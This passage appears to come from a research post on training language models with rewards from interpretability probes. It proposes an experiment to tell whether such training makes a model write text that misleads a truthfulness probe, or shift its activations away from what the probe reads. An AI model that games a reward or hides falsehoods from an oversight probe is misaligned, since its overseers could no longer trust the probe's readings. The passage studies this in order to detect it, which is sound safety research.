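Some of the disagreement is about whether to do this research at all. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that it would be a mistake not to find out whether such methods help. Its writer has worked on them, but does not know whether using them in the most advanced models would be beneficial overall. A comment on *goodfire and training on interpretability* notes that human compassion seems to depend on rewards triggered by learned representations, and usually lasts. The commenter also thinks that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards would make matters worse, and that telling the good ways from the bad requires a theory.

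### A measurement that would decide it

Researchers could extend Fel and colleagues' comparison by training many copies of one model with the same probe reward. Some copies would get their scores from the live model with both terms, some from the live model with only the first, and some from a frozen copy. Training should continue long after the behavior stops improving, since a failure may take time to appear. People who did not help label the probes' training data would check the models' claims at regular intervals.

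The researchers should have each trained model read the same fixed set of answers, as well as measuring how many of the model's current errors the original probe catches. The share of current errors caught can fall even when neither the probe nor the model's representation of falsehood has changed. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and the probe catches 56. If training eliminates half of those 56 and none of the others, the probe catches 28 of the remaining 72, so its catch rate falls from 56% to 39%.

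| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The reward rises but the true error rate does not fall | The model has learned to write text that misleads the probe |
| The original probe gets worse on the fixed answers | The model's activations have moved away from what the probe reads |
| Newly fitted linear probes also get worse on them | The concept is gone from the layer or no longer linearly readable |

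The critics would be right if these failures eventually appeared in every group and the frozen copy only delayed them. Goodfire's position would be much stronger if, with a frozen copy, the true error rate kept falling as the reward rose and the original probe stayed accurate on the fixed answers. Repeating the comparison with SAE features would show whether the result holds for features that nobody had labeled in advance.
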